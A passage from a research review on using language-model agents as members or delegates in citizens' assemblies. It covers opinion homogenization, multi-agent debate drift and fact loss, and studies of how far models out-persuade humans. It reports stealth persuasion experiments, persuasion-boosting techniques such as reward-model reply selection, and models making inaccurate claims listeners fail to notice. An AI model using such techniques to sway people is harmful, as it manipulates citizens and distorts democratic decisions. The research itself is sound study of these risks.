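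The human gain also has a wide interval, from 0.026 to 0.196, which overlaps with the models' interval. The people also received a much stronger treatment, in real assemblies with experts and moderators, while the agents had two rounds of speeches and a paragraph of norms. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the DRI rose most when members prepared for deliberation together, for example by drawing up their own rules for the discussion, but Flechtner's agents did no such preparation. The comparison shows that this simple set-up falls short of an assembly, but not how much of the shortfall comes from the models.

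The difference in spread is much larger, but the design explains part of it. All five agents in each single-model group had the same instructions, and Flechtner set the models' randomness to zero, so the agents could hardly be expected to differ much. Groups that mixed model families had a spread of about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

Jang and colleagues tested newer models and found too little variety even when they gave the agents different identities. They had the models, mainly GPT-6-sol, answer policy questions from two national surveys as 640 fictional South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Almost all the agents preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave pay, while 61% of real respondents did. On the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second options 46% to 47% of the time,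 compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same traits. An assembly of such agents could match the population on every trait organisers use for selection but lack most of its opinions.

Flechtner also reports that human groups converge during deliberation while the models drift slightly apart. This contrast is weaker than the one in starting spread. The models' spread grew by only 0.3 from a base of 6.5, and they started so close together that they had little room to converge. In the transcripts, they mostly elaborated different parts of a position they already shared. In addition, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that deliberating human groups converged on some issues and diverged on others.

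Flechtner describes a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared 54 individual models' answers to the same kind of survey with those of 526 people in 24 assembly cases. They scored each model on how consistently its considerations and policy rankings aligned with those of the human participants. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. Even so, 31 of the 54 models performed about as well as people on average, and the newest reasoning models had no clear advantage. The people had just finished deliberating, while the models answered without seeing any of the discussion. A delegate in a real assembly would have heard the debate, and a model that has read the transcripts might do better.

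### Where the discussion ends up

Agents that start with different views may not keep them. In 2024 Taubenfeld and colleagues had language models debate as partisans of opposing sides. Whatever their persona, the agents drifted towards the underlying model's default stance. Later studies have examined this drift with newer models. Fulay and colleagues found a similar effect when individual models voted as trustees.

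Jang and colleagues used the same debate format, with six agents and three rounds. Some groups began with all six agents on one side of a question, some with all six on the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions, the groups ended with similar shares of agents on each side regardless of where they had started, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the beginning. On five of the seven, the share of real South Koreans who held the position was outside the range of the groups' final shares, so the groups were not converging on public opinion.

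In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts as well as positions. They took 710 moral dilemmas from an internet forum and 1,044 public issues from news articles, broke each into short factual statements, and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 and received some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no. The agents then discussed each issue for three rounds.

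By the last round, between 22% and 72% of the important facts had disappeared from the whole group's messages, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose messages. Some of this loss would happen without a discussion, because models shorten text when they rewrite it. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that worked alone for three rounds lost 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion. The surviving facts tended to be more general.

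An agent that stops repeating a fact might still take it into account, so a fact's absence from the last message is an imperfect sign that it was lost. But there was some effect on judgment. Wan and colleagues selected dilemmas on which people largely agreed and on which a single model gave the accepted answer when it had all the facts. Groups of agents got 19% of these wrong. On the contested issues, the majority's final answer matched the same model's answer when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases. Chance would produce a match about half the time, so the model's default answer clearly influenced the outcome but didn't fully determine it.

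This pull can be useful when the model's default is correct. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* reports that groups of agents posing as Democrats and Republicans moved towards more accurate beliefs through deliberation, as human groups do. Those beliefs could be more or less accurate because the questions had factual answers. An assembly deciding what error rate to tolerate in an emergency call system also needs facts, but facts can't settle how its members should weigh delays against mistakes. Drift towards a default on that question would replace the members' values with the model's.

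### People who write with a model's help

Homogenization can also affect members who speak for themselves. Flechtner cites Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), who found that people who write with language models shift towards more uniform language and cultural patterns. If the Snohomish members had all asked a chatbot to tidy up their draft proposals, two drafts based on quite different reasons might have looked like duplicates.

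Members who use similar wording may still hold different views, though. A writing tool may also help a member who finds writing difficult to get her point across, and the group would then hear a view it might otherwise have missed. To tell the two effects apart, organisers could ask members for their positions and reasons before and after they use the tool. Comparing only the finished texts would exaggerate the loss if the tool changed the style but not the reasons.

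### Possible remedies

Delegates might differ more if they knew more about their principals. Jang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their fictional South Koreans. With no information about a person, the model's answers missed the real survey results by 41 percentage points on average. Four demographic facts reduced the error to 30 points, but with a full life story it was still 31. However, the life stories were synthetic and did not come from interviews about the policies. Interviews on the topic itself, like those on Habermolt and in Agora, look more promising than extra biography.

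A good interview gives a delegate a distinct starting position, but the delegate still has to hold that position for good reasons during the debate. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, about half of the agents switched sides when their starting positions were left unstated, but far fewer did on all six models when a single line in the prompt restated the position. Wan and colleagues also found that groups kept a wider range of positions when agents were told to be stubborn, but these groups lost nearly as many facts as groups without that instruction. Designers can therefore preserve the spread of views by reminding delegates what their principals think, but the result is closer to a survey of the principals than to a deliberation.

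Organisers could also require delegates to run on different models. Suppose that 100 delegates are divided equally among five models. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3 between delegates on the same model and 0.05 between delegates on different models. The average correlation is then about 0.1, and the delegates count as about 9 independent voices, compared with 3.3 if they all ran on one model. This improvement depends on different models making different errors.

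Before discussion, the errors of different models sometimes cancel when their answers are averaged. In Jang and colleagues' simulation of the South Korean nuclear poll, four models underestimated the panel's initial support for resuming construction and two overestimated it, so the average across all six was 54.8%, close to the real 57%. After discussion, all six were too low, and their average was 41.5% compared with the panel's 59.2%. The close match at the start may be luck, since this is a single question. But the later result shows that discussion can undo the benefit of averaging different models, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Each of these debates used only one model, so a debate between different models might have produced more accurate results.

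Wan and colleagues put GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 into the same discussions. These mixed groups kept 60% of the important facts on the news issues. Fully connected groups that used only one model kept 32% with GPT-4.1, 65% with Gemini 3 and 72% with Qwen 3.5, an average of 56%. The mixed groups therefore did about as well as the single-model average, and worse than Gemini or Qwen alone.

A third approach is to base the agents on what real participants said. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 deliberations on three topics with two models. For each topic, Flechtner sorted the members of a real assembly into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then described each cluster's outlook in six to eight sentences, and each of the five agents received one description. The spread of views rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human figure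 of 18.8. The DRI did not improve, with an estimated effect of −0.058 that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The agents also changed their minds differently from people. In the human assemblies, agreement on policies rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. Among the agents, agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on policies hardly changed. Flechtner interprets this as a sign that the models adjust their values to fit their policies, although in deliberation participants are supposed to choose policies that fit their values.

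Other explanations are possible. The agents had instructions to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the discussion and the surveys, which discourages changes of mind. The personas were also more extreme than the people behind them, because each description drew on the five considerations where its cluster differed most from the average. Every cluster got one seat regardless of size, although on energy policy one cluster contained 14 people and another only one. The spread of 27.7 may therefore reflect the use of five exaggerated personas, and human groups composed that way might not reason well together either. A fairer test would use delegates based on individual interviews, in the proportions found among real members, with instructions to change their minds when their principals would.

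For now, Flechtner would let models support human deliberation but not count as members of it. Jang and colleagues think models could be useful for gathering arguments. Over the course of a debate, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Human members could weigh such a list without assuming it represents public opinion. But Jang and colleagues had no record of the arguments real people would make, so they could not check what was missing. Rerunning a debate with the same model is unlikely to bring up a consideration that the model leaves out by default.

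## What articulate and high-status members do to a group's opinion

A list of arguments from a language model helps an assembly only if its members judge arguments on their merits. Critics of deliberation doubt that people do, because confident and educated speakers seem to get their way in many discussions. A language model is fluent and well informed, so research on such speakers gives a first idea of what a model might do as a member or delegate.

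### The objection

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political theorist Lynn Sanders argued that a forum that asks for calm, rational argument favours people who already talk that way. She thought teaching everyone else to argue better would not help much, because prejudice affects who gets a hearing: "Some people might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are" (quoted in Levine).

*Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) summarises the jury studies that Sanders relied on. Men spoke more than women, higher-income jurors spoke more than others, and those who spoke more had more influence on their fellow jurors. The foreperson was almost always a man. These are correlations, and some jurors may have talked more because they had more to contribute.

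Levine thinks the concern is serious but points out that privileged people can also refuse to give reasons, as autocrats do, and that people with little power have often demanded them. A rule that everyone must give reasons can therefore restrain the powerful, but it would do little to restrain a language model, which can produce reasons for almost any position.

Sanders objects that advantaged members speak more and get more attention, and that the group's opinion ends up closer to theirs. Either claim could be true without the other.

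### Measuring whose view wins

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), tested the second claim on 21 Deliberative Polls, eleven of them in the United States and five in Britain. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. Luskin and colleagues counted as advantages being a man, having more education than the median participant in the same poll, and having more income than that median.

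They placed attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Ā₁ and Ā₂ be a group's average attitude before and after the discussion, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, which show how widely members' attitudes spread around the average. Then

Homogenization: H = s₁ − s₂

Polarization: P = (Ā₂ − Ā₁) × S

Domination: D = (Ā₂ − Ā₁) × R

S is +1 if the group's average starts above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it starts below, so P is positive when the group moves towards the nearer extreme. R is +1 if the advantaged members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below it, so D is positive when the group moves in their direction.

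Suppose half of a group has more education than the other half. The educated half starts at 0.70 and the rest at 0.30, which makes the average 0.50. After the discussion the average is 0.58. The educated members started above the average, so R is +1 and

D = (0.58 − 0.50) × 1 = +0.08

If the average had fallen to 0.42 instead, D would have been −0.08, which Luskin and colleagues call opposition.

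D measures the change in the average, regardless of who caused it or why, so different events can produce the same +0.08. The less educated half might rise from 0.30 to 0.50 while the educated half falls to 0.66. If everyone within each half agreed, the standard deviation would also fall from 0.20 to 0.08, a homogenization of +0.12. Or an expert might convince everybody, and both halves would rise by 0.08 without either having influenced the other.

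| Measure | Average | Share of pairs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | +0.008 | at most 48.5% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | at most 48.5% |
| Domination by those with higher incomes | below +0.0005 | at most 48.5% |
| Domination by those with all three advantages | −0.015 | at most 48.5% |

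If social pressure had driven these changes, all the averages should be well above zero and each effect should occur in far more than half of the pairs. Only homogenization occurred more often than its opposite, and it was weak. If two people at the edges of a group of twenty each moved 0.1 towards the average, they would produce slightly more homogenization than this. Members still changed their opinions, and their attitudes moved by 0.203 on average, about a fifth of the scale.

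Luskin and colleagues conclude that members mostly weighed the arguments. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Groups would also drift towards their advantaged members about half the time if people's answers merely changed at random between the two surveys. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other on average, which mutual persuasion could explain, but chance could partly explain it too. The groups had only about 15 members each, so some of the initial gaps between the two sides probably arose by chance, and such gaps tend to shrink when people answer again.

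An American event gives better evidence that members influence one another. In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks gathered nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget deficit, and seated them at random at tables of about ten. The random seating let researchers compare people whose tablemates leaned left with people whose tablemates leaned right. They also used a statistical model to separate real changes of opinion from wavering answers.

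People's opinions moved towards those of their tablemates, but conservatives at conservative tables and liberals at liberal tables did not become especially extreme. On single policies, such as a federal sales tax, tablemates' opinions also changed together in ways that their left-right positions did not explain. Among those who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards spending cuts and conservatives towards higher taxes on the rich. This suggests that information caused some of the change, although people may also call a discussion informative because it changed their minds. The researchers did not analyse what people said or test whether educated or confident tablemates had more influence.

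### Who talks and who seems influential

Siu examined both of Sanders's claims in five American Deliberative Polls, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long or how often they spoke. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for 20 minutes on average and white participants for 13.

Privileged members did not pull their groups towards their own views either. On average, 51.5% of groups moved towards the initial view of men, 54.2% towards that of graduates, 52.6% towards that of people with higher incomes and 48.4% towards that of white participants. Graduates came closest to an exception, with 71.4% of groups moving towards their view in one poll.

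Siu also tested whether people who talk more have more influence, whatever their status. She weighted each member's opinion by how much that member had spoken, then checked whether the others moved towards the weighted average. None of the five estimates was statistically significant, and only two were in the expected direction. But this test covers only two of the polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify the speakers. It could easily have missed a moderate effect.

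Groups with more graduates or more white members gave fewer reasons for their opinions. Siu suggests that people who are sure of their standing may feel less need to justify themselves, and that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least. If so, counting words or reasons is a poor way to detect influence.

Both studies have authors with close ties to the Deliberative Poll. James Fishkin, one of Luskin's co-authors, devised it, and Siu is deputy director of the Stanford centre that studies it. The studies' findings also apply only to discussions with trained moderators.

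The results differ in groups without a moderator. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five and asked each group to choose the fairest way to redistribute money that its members would later earn. They randomly assigned how many women each group had and whether it needed a majority or a unanimous vote. If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the speaking time.

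| Group | Voting rule | Average man's share of speaking time | Average woman's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 woman, 4 men | Majority | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 1 woman, 4 men | Unanimous | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 4 women, 1 man | Majority | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| 4 women, 1 man | Unanimous | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A group that must decide unanimously needs every member's consent, so it has a reason to hear everyone. Karpowitz and colleagues found that the unanimous rule brought a lone woman close to an equal share of the speaking time but gave a lone man much more than that.

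After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. People who had talked more got more votes, and under majority rule a lone woman never came first. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59% of the combined effect of the voting rule and the number of women on the gap in perceived influence. Interruptions also affected perceived influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when there were few women and the majority decided, women received more negative interruptions than positive ones. Those women then seemed less influential to themselves and to others.

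These results support Sanders's first claim, at least for groups that run themselves. They do not contradict Siu's finding that talkative members had no detectable extra influence, because Siu measured changes of opinion and Karpowitz and colleagues measured impressions. A person who talks a lot may look influential without changing anyone's mind. The experiment was limited to white Americans at two sites, and they discussed the distribution of money, a subject on which groups may be readier to defer to men.

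### Union leaders in workers' discussions

The closest human parallel to seating a persuasive model in an assembly comes from a study in Myanmar. For *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) worked with the country's largest union confederation in the months before talks on the national minimum wage, then 4,800 kyat (about $3.54) a day. Garment workers from 17 factories met in 202 groups of five or six to discuss what the new minimum should be.

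Each group was randomly assigned a union leader from the workers' own factory, a leader from another factory, or no leader. The leaders were fellow factory workers who recruited and advised members for the union. On average, they were more extroverted and conscientious than other workers. Staff did not announce the leaders or give them any instructions.

After a 30-minute discussion, the workers answered a survey. In groups without a leader, a worker's preferred wage was on average 1,194 kyat away from the wage union leaders preferred. A leader's presence cut this distance by 266 kyat, or 22%, and reduced the spread of preferences within the group by 29%. The workers did not move detectably closer to the view of their own group's median member, so the leaders were not just helping each group settle on its median view.

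The leaders hardly used their position, identifying themselves as union leaders in only 5 of 105 groups, according to the transcripts. They made up less than a fifth of the members, but in 36.5% of the groups they were the first to mention the wage that the group later wrote down. This last figure is approximate because the transcripts did not name the speakers, so transcribers had to infer who the leader was.

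Workers spoke about a third fewer words when a leader was present, but they reported being more engaged and were much more likely to feel that the group had reached a consensus. Observers also rated these discussions as more active. An organiser who relied on satisfaction surveys would have seen only positive results and missed that workers were speaking less.

This influence may or may not have been undue. Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whose preferred wage was better. Union leaders may have known more about the risk that a high minimum wage would cost jobs, in which case workers might have accepted the leaders' view after full consideration.

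The experiment also shows a weakness in the measure of domination. Before the discussions, leaders and workers preferred almost the same wage on average, about 7,500 kyat, but the workers' preferences varied far more. The leaders mainly influenced workers whose preferences were far from the union's, moving them closer to it. Luskin and colleagues' formulas would probably have shown clear homogenization but a domination score near zero, so an organiser who tracked only the group's average could have missed the leaders' influence.

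Leaders from other factories are the better comparison for a language model, which has no workmates in the room. These leaders brought workers about 211 kyat closer to their own union's view, compared with 302 kyat for leaders from the same factory. The estimate for outside leaders was not statistically significant (p = 0.139), and the two estimates were too imprecise to show whether the effects differed. Outside leaders may therefore have had nearly as much influence as leaders from the same factory, or very little.

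### Why the results differ

Deliberative Polls have several safeguards that the other two settings lacked.

| | Deliberative Polls | Redistribution experiment | Myanmar discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Trained to draw out every member | None | Staff explained the task and observed |
| Information | Balanced briefing and opposing experts | Short description of the options | Short background on the minimum wage |
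| Task | Members make up their own minds | Group chooses one principle | Group summarises its opinions |
| Final answers | Anonymous questionnaire | Secret ballot | Individual survey |
| Length | About a day or more | 25 minutes on average | 30 minutes |

Luskin and colleagues stress that Deliberative Polls ask for no group decision, so nobody has to give way for the sake of agreement. Organisers also discourage members from announcing before the end which policy they prefer, and random assignment gives each group a mix of people and views. Siu considers the moderators perhaps the most important safeguard. Both explanations are plausible, but of these studies, only Karpowitz and colleagues' experiment varied a safeguard, the voting rule, to see what difference it made. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic evidence exists on the effects of particular features.

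The contrast may also be due less to safeguards than to who the influential members were. The richer members of a Deliberative Poll disagree with each other, and many don't want to persuade anyone, whereas a union leader has a position to promote and experience promoting it. None of these studies placed such an advocate in a moderated poll, so a Deliberative Poll might be just as susceptible to one as the workers' groups were.

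### A language model at the same table

These studies involved only people, so they offer only indirect evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a fluent model. Anonymous questionnaires should still help, because members can disagree with the model without anyone knowing. But they protect against pressure to conform, not against persuasion. In Myanmar, the leaders' influence showed up even in surveys that workers answered individually.

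Not having to reach a group decision should also help, but citizens' assemblies usually have to reach one. In Snohomish County, for example, a proposal needed 80% support to pass. Such a high threshold gives members a reason to settle on whatever wording seems likely to win, and a fluent model could supply that wording. If the model also had a vote, a rule close to unanimity might give it the kind of leverage that lone men had in the groups Karpowitz and colleagues studied.

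Limiting a model's speaking time like anyone else's would keep it from crowding out other members, but might not reduce its influence much. The Myanmar leaders who most resembled elected union presidents left workers more room to speak than other leaders did, yet brought them at least as close to the union's view. A balanced briefing would probably protect members less against a model than against human speakers, because a model can answer any objection with material that the briefing leaves out and members cannot check on the spot.

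Random assignment scatters confident people with different views across the tables, so their effects partly cancel out. It would lose much of this value if the same model spoke at every table. Suppose an assembly has ten tables of equal size, each with one persuasive member who can move the table's average by 0.05. If five of these members favour a proposal and five oppose it, the assembly's average does not change. If the same model takes their place at all ten tables and argues for the same side, the assembly's average moves by the full 0.05. The actual shift would depend on how persuasive models are compared with people.

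## How persuasive language models are compared with people

In text conversations, recent language models change people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its three studies of political attitudes, each participant rated agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

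| Persuader | Preparation | Shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
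| Models held to the debaters' pace and message length | None | about 9.7 |
| Models without limits | None | about 13 |

The shifts are relative to a control group that chatted with a model about a non-political subject. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the models' average.

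Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The Snohomish County proposal that fell one vote short had six opponents, if everyone voted. If those six had responded like the survey participants, about three would have changed sides after talking to a model and one or two after talking to a person, and either would have been enough to pass the proposal. In a vote that close, whether anyone argues at length with each opponent, which a model can easily do, may matter more than how persuasive the speaker is. However, the members had spent three weekends on the subject, so they would probably have been harder to persuade.

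The effect extends to behaviour. In a fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

### Earlier and narrower comparisons

Older models had a smaller advantage or none. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found that 200 people who discussed civil policy in Hebrew changed their opinions about as much with a model as with a person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people argue assigned sides in ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or another participant. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people unless it had personal facts about its opponent, such as age, gender, education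 and politics. With those facts, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that the model would win 64.4% (1.812 / 2.812) of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which later results suggest was a serious handicap.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to steer others towards particular answers in a ten-question quiz, and paid the quiz takers for being right. Quiz takers chose the answer they were steered towards 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power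 of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results varied widely between studies and that context explained much of the variation.

Researchers have also compared models with campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from 2025. In the first, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by 20.3 points, about 50% more. The conversational format could account for most of this difference, since in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

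In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues found large differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points on average, and Grok 4 by 11.8. Anthis and colleagues saw a similar inequality when AI delegates bargained with each other, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it would persist with human listeners.

### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2026 contest, models wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

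The researchers think models are more persuasive because they make more factual claims. Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the limited models persuaded no better than the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation afterwards.

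The 2025 study had already found evidence that information makes models more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques from campaign research, such as restating the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

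When Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction about facts, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with larger shifts, but urging people to act, for instance by calling a representative, was strongly associated with them. However, the models may have suggested action only once somebody seemed to agree. The GPT-5 result does not have this problem because it comes from random assignment, so more facts do not make every model more persuasive.

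A model's persuasiveness also depends on how it was trained. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The study also used a separate model trained to predict which replies would persuade. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If an assembly let people bring their own delegates, an interest group could bring one made more persuasive in this way.

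Personalizing messages appears to increase persuasion less than many people feared. Across three methods of personalization, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 points. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the GPT-4 debate results, which had seemed to be the exception. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A delegate or moderator that has interviewed every member would know far more about them than these models knew about their listeners, so the results do not rule out a larger effect in an assembly.

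Longer contact does not necessarily add to a model's influence. The limited models kept people talking for as many turns as the unlimited ones, but persuaded them less. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost about one point of compliance with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that when quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% beforehand to 60.5% afterwards. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in the same situation. Assembly members who spend several days with the same model might also learn to distrust it, but errors are harder to notice in a policy proposal than in a trivia answer.

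### Persuasion and accuracy

More persuasive settings often produced less accurate claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. It made an average of 22.1 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, and 29.7% of them, or six or seven per conversation, were inaccurate.

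The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If so, developers could reduce inaccuracy without giving up much persuasiveness. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

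Listeners do not reliably notice the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

### How long the effects last

After a month, participants in the 2025 study kept between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had caused. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. This decay limits the harm to public opinion, but it would protect an assembly much less, because members vote within days or weeks of the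 discussion and their recommendation stands even if they later change their minds.

Models also have far less influence when they argue in passing, while people are using them for something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

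The main obstacle to stealth persuasion was that the chatbot often had no opportunity to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies. However, an assembly is much more like a survey experiment, because it has a fixed subject, organisers often pay the members to attend, and everyone expects to hear arguments.

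### Models inside human groups

Nearly all of these experiments paired one person with one model. In an assembly, other members can answer the model or add to the pressure by agreeing with it.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents that all took the same side. The discussion content was the same in each condition. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and their opinions moved further. Five agents did not produce a larger shift than three, and more participants rejected their arguments and moved the other way. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested a setup in which an agent friendly with the participant let another agent persuade it. Participants tended to be persuaded too.

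People might conform because they want to fit in or because they treat agreement as evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed findings on both, including one study in which people did not regard several agreeing agents as more reliable than one. That would be sensible, since agents that share a model also share its errors. But Song and colleagues' participants mostly described wanting to belong to the group, and knowing about shared errors would do little to reduce that desire.

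Influence can also run from people to models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents exchanged descriptions in pairs over 40 rounds until a shared wording emerged. Each group's wording moved towards the other's. This finding concerns vocabulary rather than policy, but it is relevant to assemblies because they also vote on wording.

Some designs use a model's ability to argue to stop a group from agreeing too soon. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best job candidate. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. A model that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate. With its help, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. Because the model did all three jobs, the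 result cannot show how much the counterarguments contributed. Groups could also find the correct answer by pooling their facts, whereas many questions before an assembly have no such answer.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that people raised a wider range of arguments when a bot introduced missing ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an agent playing devil's advocate made junior members feel less alone. One said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one questioned whether it was worth the extra effort. A model in this role can be useful without persuading anyone, because it makes it easier for people who already disagree to say so.

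These group experiments leave out the case that matters most for AI delegates, where a model argues for one side in a moderated group whose human members can reply to it. The model's behavior would depend on its instructions. For example, the model peers in *Ethics Training Agents* agreed with nearly everything, while the models in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds.

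### A model's advantages at the table

The best-supported advantage of a model is its ability to answer each point immediately and at length. Spoken discussion would reduce this advantage. At about 150 words a minute, a 294-word message takes about two minutes to read aloud, and a moderator who divides speaking time among participants would not allow many messages of that length. With this limit, a model might be about as persuasive as it was at the debaters' pace, which is still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, who make up the rest of the group. An assembly that uses written messages would have to build the limit into its software.

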